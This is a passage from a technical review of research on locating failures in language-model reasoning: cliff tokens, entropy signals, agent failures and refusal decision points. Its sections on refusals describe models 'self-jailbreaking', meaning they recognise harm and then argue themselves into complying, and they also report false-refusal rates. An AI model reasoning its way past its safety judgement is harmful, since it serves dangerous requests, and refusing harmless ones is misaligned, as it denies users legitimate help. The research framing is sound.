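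### Deterministic, uncertain and sampled-off cliffs

Ko and colleagues sort cliffs by how the model came to choose the token. A *sampled-off* cliff is a token that the model sampled even though another was more probable. In an *uncertain* cliff, the model wrote its most probable token, but the entropy was at least 0.056 nats, so other tokens had a real chance. In a *deterministic* cliff, the model also wrote its most probable token, but the entropy was below that limit, so the token's probability was above 0.99. Six of the 709 cliffs fit none of these types.

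The table shows the percentage of each model's cliffs that belong to each type. The last column gives the share of all the model's tokens, cliffs or not, that meet the deterministic condition.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Deterministic among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8 | 41.9 | 28.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 34.4 | 17.7 | 69.1 |
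| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0 | 28.8 | 62.2 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 | 25.3 | 54.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 25.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 | 29.8 | 21.4 | 77.6 |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, the deterministic share rises with model size and the sampled-off share falls. Ko and colleagues conclude that larger models fail less through unlucky draws and more through tokens they generate with near-certainty. They also find that Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B nearly always preferred the same token at each other's deterministic cliffs, and suggest that the two share a bias.

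There is a mathematical problem with this reading. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after every possible next token, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. Let q be the probability of the token that the model wrote, V the success probability after it, and V′ the average success probability after the alternatives. Then

drop = [qV + (1 − q)V′] − V = (1 − q)(V′ − V)

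V′ − V can't exceed 1, so the drop can't exceed 1 − q. At a deterministic cliff q is above 0.99, so the true drop is below 0.01. The rule requires an estimated drop of at least 0.18, so nearly all of it must come from sampling noise or some side effect of restarting the model. If a model is almost certain to write a token, the harm was already in the prefix.

This suggests a simpler explanation for the trend with size: larger models may have fewer real cliffs, so false ones make up more of the total. We can roughly estimate the false share by assuming that false cliffs are equally likely at near-certain tokens and at others. Near-certain tokens are 69.1% of all Qwen3-8B's tokens, so they should have about the same share of its false cliffs. They account for 47.9% of all its cliffs, so about 69% of its cliffs would be false (0.479/0.691). The same calculation gives 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and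 12% for Llama-3.2-1B. The Qwen models' smaller gaps in the test with fresh continuations are consistent with this explanation. The agreement between the two Qwen models is also unsurprising, because when one model predicts a token with near certainty, a related model usually predicts it too.

The evidence for sampled-off cliffs is much better. Tokens other than the most probable one make up only 2.5% to 5% of what these models write, but 18% to 62% of their cliffs. When Ko and colleagues replaced the 17 sampled-off cliffs in Qwen3-8B's solutions with the most probable token, the success probability rose in 15 cases. Training models to avoid sampled-off and uncertain cliffs also generally helped them more than training on deterministic ones. The formula allows large drops at sampled-off cliffs, since a token with a probability of 0.2 can lower the success probability by up to 0.8. If the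 AIME drop from 0.69 to 0.34 is accurate, the formula implies that the model gave the token a probability of at most 0.47.

### Finding the drop with fewer continuations

Testing every token in a solution of T tokens requires generating about NT²/2 tokens, where N is the number of continuations sampled from each prefix. This total grows with the square of the solution's length because a longer solution has more prefixes and longer continuations. With 64 continuations per prefix, a 500-token solution requires about 8 million generated tokens, and a 10,000-token chain of thought requires about 3.2 billion.

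Testing fewer prefixes would take less computation. Ko and colleagues compared the success probability only at every fourth token, using the same rule. This found 41% of the cliffs, and 40% of the passages it flagged contained none. They attribute the misses to drops that the model recovers from within four tokens. However, sampling noise would also produce such brief dips, so the every-token search may be a less reliable standard than this comparison requires.

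*Forking Fast* supports that suspicion. With 200 continuations per position, repeated measurements of the same solution differed about as much as random sampling alone would predict, so the token-to-token jitter in curves built from fewer continuations is mostly noise. To reduce it, the paper first detects the few abrupt changes, then averages neighbouring positions between them. Together with wider spacing between sampled positions, this cuts the compute to about an eighth with a small increase in error. But wider spacing makes the abrupt changes harder to locate. With 30 continuations per position, the error near them rose from 0.07 to 0.16 as the spacing went from 4 tokens to 16, and by 32 tokens the method had in effect missed them. The averaging also stopped helping at the largest changes, which matter most for finding a failure.

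Another way to reduce computation is to sample more continuations only where the result is close. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) looks for the first reasoning step where the success probability has fallen by more than a set fraction of its value at the start of the solution. It adds continuations when an estimate is near that limit and stops once the confidence interval shows that the solution has crossed it. It leaves later steps unlabelled because their low success probability may result from the earlier loss. Comparing each step with the start also catches a gradual decline, which comparing neighbouring tokens can miss.

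High token entropy often reflects a choice of wording that makes no difference to the answer, so it can be a poor guide to where to resample, even though calculating it takes much less compute than resampling everywhere. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) resampled one long chain of thought by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think at each of its 128 line breaks. The success probability moved between 0.62 and 1.00 in the first quarter, while the model repeatedly set up a calculation, got it wrong and corrected it. The probability later settled at 1, but six of the ten places with the highest entropy scores were in this settled part.

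### Larger models, agents and unknown answers

The models in the cliff study are small, and their solutions are much shorter than those of current reasoning models. Bachmann and colleagues studied larger models, resampling AIME 2024 solutions that ended correctly, with 128 continuations per point. They found sharp drops in 40% of the solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and 18% of those by Qwen3-32B. Each drop spans a short stretch of text, so it doesn't show whether a single token was responsible.

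In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a coding agent that used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each step was an action by the agent and its result. For each of 47 failed runs, they rebuilt the state of the computer at successive steps and restarted the agent from there. They first ran eight continuations every few steps, then narrowed down the location of the largest drops by running up to 32 continuations on either side. They needed only 331 continuations per run on average.

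They then asked four frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read each failed run and mark its first mistake. The models marked 95 different steps, and at 64 of them the estimated success probability did not drop. With as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, a real drop of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily go unnoticed, so some of those labels may be more accurate than this result suggests. The location of the largest drop was also uncertain. In 34 of the 47 runs, the drop chosen for closer study shrank on retesting and another became the largest, so only 13 runs had 32 continuations on both sides of the largest drop.

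Many of the agent's failures had no sudden drop. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and *erosion* if the loss is more spread out. About two thirds of the first-mistake labels were in runs with erosion.

The length limit on continuations can also distort the results. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) cut solutions by two small reasoning models at successive points and gave each continuation 1,024 tokens to finish its reasoning. Success often jumped partway through, which could look like a sudden insight. But with a limit of 4,096 tokens, one of the models could solve the same problems after only 16 tokens of the original solution. The jump came where the remaining reasoning became short enough to fit the limit. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh attempt that had the same total number of tokens.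 The text already written explained the jump in only 1 of 178 combinations of problem and model. In the cliff study, solutions to AIME problems could be 8,192 tokens long but continuations only 4,096, so some of the early estimates may be too low, which would create false rises rather than false cliffs.

Resampling can only locate a loss if the model sometimes succeeds. Abdin and colleagues kept only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and Shen and colleagues found that 21 of their 150 coding tasks had between two and six successes in eight runs. The method also needs a way to score each ending, which is easy for a competition problem with a known answer or a program with a set of tests. Bigelow and colleagues don't need a known answer. They record which final answers the continuations reach and look for abrupt changes in their proportions. Some of the changes they found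 happened at a punctuation mark. However, without knowing the right answer, one can't tell whether such a change led the model toward it or away from it.

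## Resampling to find where a reasoning model decides to refuse

Resampling works for refusals too, because a judge can label each new ending as a refusal or an answer. A chat model without a chain of thought has to refuse or answer almost as soon as it starts to write. A reasoning model could decide before its chain of thought, during it, or as it moves to the final response. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the decision point in four open models. Three are distilled models, trained to reason by imitating a larger "teacher" model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and its training included practice in reasoning about safety rules.

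### Comparing outcomes with and without a fixed chain

In the 2026 version of their study, Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks. For their first test they added 500 more borderline requests, because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the original ones. For each request, the model being tested wrote five chains of thought and five final responses from each chain, giving up to 25 responses. A judge model that saw only the request and the response gave each response a compliance score. A refusal scored 0, and any other response scored up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing it was.

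The test compares two standard deviations. The first is taken over all 25 scores and measures how much the outcome varies when only the request is fixed. The second is taken over the five scores that share a chain, then averaged over the chains. Suppose a request has two chains with equally many responses, and every response from one scores 0 while every response from the other scores 1. The overall standard deviation is √(0.5×0.5) = 0.5, but the standard deviation within each chain is 0, because the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model writes. If the chain made no difference, both chains would lead to a similar mixture of refusals and answers, and the two standard deviations would be similar.

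| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, request fixed | Standard deviation, request and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages exaggerate the effect of the chain, because the standard deviation of five scores tends to be smaller than that of 25. Suppose a model complies in one response out of 25 by chance. The overall standard deviation is 0.196. Within chains, it is 0.4 for the chain that produced that response and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08. That is a fall of 59%, even though the chain had no effect. The falls for the three distilled models are only 38% to 49%, so their averages are weak evidence that the chain matters. GPT-OSS-20B's fall of 93% is too large to explain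 this way.

Individual requests give better evidence, and for some of them the chain clearly affects the outcome. For both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at least 32 requests had scores that varied widely overall but hardly at all within a chain. With five chains per request, this means that two always led to one outcome and three always led to the other. If the chain made no difference, the probability of such a clean split on any one request would be below one in a million.

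The test doesn't show when in the chain the model decides, because a fixed chain includes its last sentence, which may just state that the model must refuse. A request that always leads to refusal doesn't show that the model decided before it began to reason, since every chain could reach the same decision separately. In the distilled models, the same chain sometimes leads to a refusal and sometimes to an answer, so part of the decision comes after the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also reports a late change, a sharp fall in a probe's refusal score at the last tokens of the chain.

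### Resampling after each sentence

To find where a model decides whether to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the chain of reasoning after each sentence and sampled ten continuations from each prefix, starting with the prompt alone. They used only the requests for which the chain mattered most, those with an overall standard deviation of at least 0.43 and an average standard deviation within chains of at most 0.03. From these they drew 32 at random for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B.

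In the distilled Llama model, the variation dropped sharply near the start of the chain and often disappeared after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole chain.

The researchers then took opening sentences that the Llama model had written and had it continue from each one 15 times. Most of these sentences only restate the request, and the openings for a given request mean nearly the same thing. Yet for one request about fraud, five openings led to average compliance scores of 0.98, 0.87, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.00.

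The 28 listed openings cover six requests. In 11 of the openings, the model describes the request as something that a user or another person wants. These averaged 0.02, and none scored above 0.11. The other 17 mostly start on the task without mentioning who asked for it. They averaged 0.66, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 0.99. Mentioning the person who asked is therefore a good sign that a refusal will follow, but omitting that person is much less predictive of the outcome.

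The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from a different base model but had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. For 23 of the 28 openings, the average score fell on the same side of 0.5 as in the Llama model. The other five had scores between 0.18 and 0.48 in the Llama model, and the Qwen model complied more often after all five. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the link between openings and outcomes from their teacher, but they did not test the teacher or a model with a different teacher. The shared teacher is only one possible explanation, because any model might be more likely to refuse after writing that a request is harmful.

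A model's opening words also affect its mathematical reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that starting with a word such as "Okay" consistently led to longer reasoning in which the model checked and revised its steps.

### How strong the first-sentence result is

Each request had to be undecided before the chain and decided by its end, so the variation was guaranteed to disappear somewhere, and only the timing is informative. Such requests may also be rare. GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation was 0.045, so at most about 10% of its requests can have reached the 0.43 threshold. Most of the others had little variation to trace.

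The contrast between the two models is also less clear than it looks, because each was tested on its own set of requests. The three examples shown for the Llama model ask for help with fraud or disinformation, while those shown for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, such as a request for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. Any model might take longer to decide whether to refuse a borderline request. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches a model to copy the form of deliberation without its function, but they acknowledge that the two models differ in size as well as training.

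The average over 32 requests would also decline smoothly if each of GPT-OSS-20B's chains changed suddenly, but at a different sentence. The individual chains plotted in the paper seem to change gradually, which counts against this explanation, but they come from only three requests.

Ten continuations per prefix is a small sample. If a prefix still leaves a 10% chance of compliance, all ten will be refusals 35% of the time, and the outcome will look settled when it isn't. *Thought Branches* (2025), which resampled chains of thought that led a model to commit blackmail, used 100 continuations per sentence. With 100, the chance of the same mistake would be about 1 in 38,000. Sentences are also a coarse unit, because many of the openings have 20 words or more and one early word may decide how the rest of the sentence describes the request. Finding that word would require resampling after every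 token, as the cliff-token study did for mathematics.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also supports the general idea that models decide early. It sampled eight reasoning chains per request and cut them at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length. Reasoning after the first 20% rarely changed whether the model refused. Depending on the model and the set of requests, 70% to 97% of requests had the same outcome with or without reasoning, so the prompt alone may determine the outcome for many requests. However, the first 20% of a chain can contain several sentences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first sentence.

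In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a slightly later sentence signals the outcome. They read 30 responses that an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave to harmful requests. Every chain of reasoning began by restating the request, and in 26 of the 30, the next sentence indicated whether the response would be safe. The two findings are compatible, since the wording of the restatement could determine the outcome and the next sentence could reveal it. Zhou and colleagues labelled finished responses without resampling them, so they can't tell which sentence determined the outcome.

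Some chains do turn towards refusal later on. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) classified segments of chains by their role. Segments that question the request were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones, and they were the type most likely to be followed directly by a segment rejecting the request. Inserting such questions into the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model raised the share of its responses that a judge rated safe from 53% to 90% on one set of harmful requests. An outcome that looks settled when the model continues on its own can therefore still change if someone adds a sentence.

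### Models that argue themselves into complying

A chain of thought can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request when nobody is attacking it. Yong and Bach (*Self-Jailbreaking*, 2025) studied models that had received extra reasoning training on harmless material such as mathematics, science and code. The models gave harmful responses to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training, and to 60% to 95% afterwards. In 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, the chain contained at least one sentence in which the model reasoned its way around its own safety training, which Yong and Bach call *self-jailbreaking*. Typically the model assumes that the user is a researcher, or that the request is for a story.

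In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain still included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, the answer was correctly "no" 95% to 99% of the time.

In one chain of 26 sentences, the model raises a legal objection in sentence 6 and suggests an educational purpose in sentence 7. It makes more excuses in sentences 10, 16, 21 and 23, and raises new doubts in between. No single sentence stands out as the point where the model gave in. One chain can't show where excuses usually occur, and Yong and Bach do not plot their positions across many chains.

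They did test how self-jailbreaking sentences affect the model's activations. In 102 cases, they stopped at such a sentence and regenerated it until it contained no excuse. They then compared how far the original and replacement sentences moved the activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for the request's perceived harmfulness. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements changed the scores by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The earlier text was the same in both versions, so the sentence caused the difference. But the comparison doesn't show how many harmful responses would have become refusals.

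Two other results from Yong and Bach suggest that the excuses are only part of the decision. In the model they examined most closely, reasoning training had already moved the activations towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before the chain began. When they added 50 examples of safety reasoning to that model's training data, its attack success rate fell from 80% to 5%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, so a model can write an excuse and still refuse.

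Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, report a similar failure on 2,000 requests from a jailbreak collection. They divide each chain of reasoning into three stages, in which the model recognises a risk, analyses it and chooses how to respond. In nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed, the model recognised the harm and then overrode its own judgement while analysing the risk. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. In more than half of these cases, the model assumed that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable. In most of the rest, it reinterpreted the request as harmless. Overrides fall in the middle stage partly by definition, since they have to come after the model recognises the risk and before it chooses a response.

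These findings seem to conflict with the first-sentence result, and Yong and Bach's study and that of Yamaguchi and colleagues both include the same distilled Llama model. The opening may make compliance likely, and chains heading for compliance may then tend to contain excuses. Alternatively, the excuses may affect the outcome on requests that the opening leaves undecided. Comparing the number of refusals among continuations from just before and just after each excuse would help to distinguish these explanations.

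### Where false refusals occur

Very little work locates false refusals within a response, and the resampling results come closest. GPT-OSS-20B wrote five chains of reasoning for the surrogacy request, two of which led to a post and three to refusals. If the request is harmless, those three are false refusals, and something in the chain caused them. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not analyse false refusals separately, so it is unknown whether they form at the same point as justified ones.

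In models that answer without a chain of thought, refusals usually show in the first few words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) used this to detect refusals in seven models, on a test set that included many harmless requests. Its method generates the start of a response by greedy decoding and stops as soon as the text no longer matches any known refusal opening. But the prompt does not necessarily determine these early refusals. When Howard and colleagues sampled with much more randomness than usual, 15% to 38% of the requests that a model refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries.

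The first words of a response can also be a misleading sign of refusal. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. On a mixed set of requests, its refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by refusal openings and 20.9% when judges assessed the outcome. Some refusals don't come from the model. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of those false refusals therefore have no deciding token in the model's text.

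Training experiments offer indirect evidence that the opening matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 256 refusals of harmful requests, but moved the sentence that declines the request. They then tested the copies on harmless requests containing alarming words, such as "kill" or "shoot". The copy trained with that sentence at the beginning answered 39% of them, compared with 58% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the end. A fourth copy, trained on the explanation alone, answered 71%. All four complied with between 2% and 6% of harmful requests.

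Kim and Kim also trained a copy on explanations that all began with a fixed, friendly phrase thanking the user for asking. It answered only 44% of the harmless requests, so the words of refusal were not the only cause. A fixed opening of any kind seems to make the model more likely to react to single words in the prompt. When Kim and Kim examined which words most affected the first token of the response, an isolated alarming word dominated in 61% of 79 harmless requests for the model trained on full refusals, and in none for the model trained on explanations alone. This suggests that many false refusals in such models begin at the first token, in reaction to a word in the prompt. But Kim and Kim varied the position of the refusal in the training examples, and did not resample the model's own responses to find where its false refusals became likely.

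## Uncertainty in the token probabilities of failing solutions

Reading token probabilities takes almost no compute compared with resampling, because the model calculates them anyway. The probabilities should also give some sign of a sudden failure, since a single token can sharply lower the chance of success only if the model had a real chance of writing something else.

Often, though, the model is uncertain only about wording, so uncertainty doesn't imply a drop in the chance of a correct answer. To find where a solution fails from token probabilities alone, researchers have to pick out the few uncertain tokens that affect whether it is correct.

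### Five measures of uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues compute five signals at each token of a solution. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely next tokens. The last two columns show the signals' values for invented distributions over four tokens, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Signal | Definition | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.40, 0.38, 0.14, 0.08 |
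|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Top-two margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Negative log probability | −log p₁ | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Nucleus size | Fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Near-ties | Share of tokens at least 90% as probable as the top one | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two distributions have the same entropy, but the two leading tokens are almost equally probable in the second, which gives it a smaller margin and makes it a near-tie. For open models, Thoria and colleagues used the 200 most probable tokens at each position. Only the top 20 are available for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the entropy figures for those two models are less reliable.

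None of the five signals depends on which token the model sampled. Even the negative log probability is that of the top token, whether or not the model wrote it. If the model samples an unlikely token that ruins the solution, as at a sampled-off cliff, the signals at that position show only that such a token could be sampled.

### An early peak or a steady rise

Thoria and colleagues train a separate logistic regression classifier for each of six prefix lengths and for the full text. Each classifier takes ten numbers per solution, the mean and maximum of each signal. They test each one on solutions left out of training.

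They score each classifier by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, summarises performance over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate. The table gives the scores for two combinations of model and benchmark.

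| Tokens used | Gemma4-31B, coding problems | GPT-4o, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.420 | 0.376 |
| 256 | 0.430 | 0.462 |
| 400 | 0.383 | 0.490 |
| 512 | 0.381 | 0.516 |
| 1,024 | 0.374 | 0.537 |
| 2,048 | 0.374 | 0.545 |
| Full text | 0.374 | 0.545 |

Gemma's failures are easiest to predict from the first 256 tokens, which makes 256 tokens its commitment point on this benchmark. Thoria and colleagues call this pattern *committed failure*. They interpret this as the model settling on a wrong approach early, after which its uncertainty is mostly noise. GPT-4o's score keeps rising, which they call *persistent uncertainty*. They think the model never settles on an approach, so more text keeps helping to predict the outcome.

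Failing solutions tend to be longer, so a classifier given the full text might simply be detecting length. Thoria and colleagues therefore removed everything after the final answer before computing the signals. The reasoning itself can still differ in length, however, and a longer solution has more chances to contain an extreme value, so the five maximum signals can still carry information about length.

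They report results for 23 settings, each pairing a model with a benchmark or one of its difficulty levels. They classify 14 settings as committed and 9 as persistent. In the committed settings, the best early prefix beat the full text by a pooled average of 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020).

### How well the two modes hold up

All 14 committed settings show a positive early gain. Thoria and colleagues treat each setting as a coin toss and calculate that this would happen by chance about once in 16,000 times. But a setting counts as committed only if its gain is positive, so the result is partly built in. Each gain also comes from the best of several prefixes. If six independent prefixes had no real advantage over the full text, at least one would still beat it 98% of the time. The real prefixes overlap, which lowers that figure, but a positive gain is still weak evidence.

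The individual gains are uncertain too, as the 95% interval excludes zero in only three of the 14 settings: Gemma on coding problems, Gemma on the easiest competition problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition problems. For the others, the stated rule requires at least an 80% probability that the gain is real. Judging by the published intervals, that probability for Qwen3.5-2B is only about 59% on grade-school mathematics and 72% on competition mathematics.

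Some of the persistent settings also peak early. Qwen3.5-9B on graduate-level science questions gains 0.029 at 400 tokens, and Gemma on the hardest competition problems gains 0.065 at 512. Both gains are larger than the 0.005 for GPT-4o on the science questions, a setting classed as committed. The persistent and committed modes look more like the ends of a range than separate kinds of failure.

That GPT-4o result also receives roughly 70% of the weight in the pooled average, because the average favors more precise estimates and its interval is very narrow. Without it, the average would be about 0.03, which would still be inflated by the way the settings were selected.

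A more basic problem is that the full text contains every prefix, so an ideal classifier could ignore the later tokens and would never do worse with more text. A falling score means these ten numbers lose information as the text grows, for instance because a burst of early uncertainty has less effect on the average of a long solution.

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this loss in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* by averaging uncertainty separately over the early, middle and late parts of a solution. They also include its slope and how closely it follows a straight line. On grade-school problems, their classifiers improved steadily with more text for all five models. One was Llama-3.1-8B, which Thoria and colleagues classify as committed on the same benchmark, with a peak at 512 tokens. The two studies also sampled solutions differently, but the contrast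 suggests that the peak may depend on how uncertainty is summarized as much as on the model.

Early text can still be very informative. Grünefeld and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.801 with the first 300 tokens, close to their best score of 0.807 with complete solutions. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. However, 300 tokens can be most of the solution to a grade-school problem. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compared the accuracy of solutions whose entropy moved steadily in one direction with that of the rest. When solutions were grouped by only the first two changes in entropy between steps, the accuracy gap was 16.7 percentage points, about 76% of the gap for full solutions, but calculating those two changes already took 60% of the computation needed for the full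 solution.

Even where the early peak is real, the commitment point describes a whole set of solutions and doesn't show where any one of them fails. It also varies with the type of problem. For Qwen3.5-2B, it is 256 tokens on grade-school mathematics, 512 on science questions and 1,024 on competition mathematics.

### What the two modes imply for majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. It works well if wrong answers are scattered, but fails if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Thoria and colleagues expect wrong answers to repeat in committed failure and to scatter under persistent uncertainty. If so, uncertainty within a single solution should add most to voting in committed failure.

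The test used graduate-level science questions, with 15 solutions per question. Agreement among the answers predicted failure far better than uncertainty within one solution, with PR-AUCs of about 0.78 and 0.42. Adding the uncertainty signals to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma, the committed model, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for two persistent Qwen models. All three intervals include zero, and the order of the estimates is the opposite of what the theory suggests.

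In a second test, Thoria and colleagues examined when a developer could skip voting to save computation. They ranked questions by the confidence of a single solution. The most confident 30% included none of the 20 questions that voting got wrong for Gemma, and two of the 24 for Qwen3.5-9B. This difference between the models fits the theory, but it is only two questions. Gemma's result was the same whether the ranking used the first 400 tokens or all the text up to the answer.

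*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated attempts more directly. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each of 500 competition problems 20 times. Its wrong solutions tended to have lower entropy on problems it rarely solved than on problems it usually solved. High entropy is therefore least likely to reveal an error on the rarely solved problems, where voting is also least likely to help because right answers are a small minority.

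### Entropy spikes where errors begin

Finding where a single solution fails requires a signal at a particular point in it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for one in solutions to competition problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each chain of thought into passages at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled a passage invalid if it introduced an error that prevented a correct final answer, and people checked the labels. An *onset* is an invalid passage that directly follows a valid one.

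More than 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the chains contained exactly one invalid passage. Average entropy was much higher at the onset than in nearby passages. Invalid passages also had higher entropy than valid ones overall.

The errors appear early partly because their positions are measured as a fraction of the chain's length. Wrong chains were much longer than right ones, and most of the extra text came after the error. An error at token 1,000 is halfway through a chain of 2,000 tokens but a tenth of the way through one of 10,000.

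Zhu and colleagues also resampled from the end of the last valid passage before each onset. In just over 20% of the failed chains, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. In the other nearly 80%, every continuation failed, although Gemini had found no error in the passage they restarted from. For many of these chains, success must have been unlikely even before the mistake became visible at the labelled onset, either because of an earlier choice or because the problem was too hard for the model.

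A spike in the average around known errors also doesn't show how often spikes occur elsewhere. *EDIS* (2026) counted every place where entropy changed by more than 0.7 between neighbouring tokens. Wrong solutions had more of these spikes, but right ones had dozens too:

| Model | Spikes per right solution | Spikes per wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 49 | 82 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 37 | 134 |

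In an example from Grünefeld and colleagues, a problem about rolling a die asked how much more likely one event was than another. Qwen3-0.6B correctly worked out probabilities of 50% and 25%, but then reported their ratio, 200%, when the expected answer was the difference, 25 percentage points. Uncertainty peaked at token 500, where the model chose the ratio, reaching about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But there were many earlier peaks, and the largest came at the start of the reasoning and at the heading of the final answer, so someone who didn't already know where the error was could not have picked out the right peak.

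Many peaks in uncertainty come from choices of wording. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found high average entropy at connecting words such as "since", "therefore" and "thus". In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model was more uncertain about a harmless choice of wording than about the word it got wrong. A Llama model was tracking footballers as they swapped positions and wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder, when the answer was "right". It had given "left" a probability of 0.77 and "right" 0.22. It later began its concluding sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.25 because "After" and "Now" were nearly as likely. All three openings led to the same conclusion.

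An error can even occur at a token with almost no uncertainty, as at the deterministic cliffs that Ko and colleagues describe, although any real loss there must have happened mostly before that token.

Two tests against labelled first errors confirm that entropy locates them poorly. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how entropy changed from each step to the next in solutions where people had marked the first wrong step. For five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, the change separated first wrong steps from correct ones no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.53. The trend over a whole solution was more useful, since entropy generally fell further in correct solutions. However, the models were reading solutions written by other models. Their uncertainty may differ when they write their own, so the result doesn't contradict the spikes that Zhu and colleagues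 found.

Wen and colleagues tested how well peak entropy finds the first wrong step in flawed mathematics and logic solutions. It scored 0.13 to 0.25 out of 1 at their stricter setting. They did better by slightly disturbing the vectors that represent the earlier tokens and looking for the words whose probability changed most. The best version of this method scored 0.34 to 0.45. In the football example, the disturbance lowered the probability of "left" by 0.08 but barely changed that of "At".

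Mean entropy over a whole solution also predicts failure better than peak entropy does. In the study by Ding and colleagues, the mean gave an AUROC of 0.746 and the peak 0.677. On 463 problems that the model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, the wrong attempts had the higher mean entropy 88% of the time, so problem difficulty does not fully explain the link between entropy and failure. Entropy tends to be higher throughout a failing solution, which helps to predict the failure but not to locate it.

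### Restarting at a spike

If entropy spikes mark useful places to intervene, restarting there should improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues built GUARD to test this. It checks the entropy of the first token after each blank line. If that entropy is higher than 90% of the earlier values in the same solution, the model writes three continuations of 200 tokens. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

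Across eight benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 36.2% to 45.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7-billion one and from 61.8% to 71.3% for a 32-billion one. But GUARD also ends the reasoning as soon as the model writes "Wait" in the last fifth of the 10,000-token limit. Without this rule, the 7-billion model scored 53.0%, so most of the gain depended on finishing in time. Zhu and colleagues varied the entropy threshold but did not compare GUARD with a version that branches at random places. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that entropy spikes mark the right places to branch.

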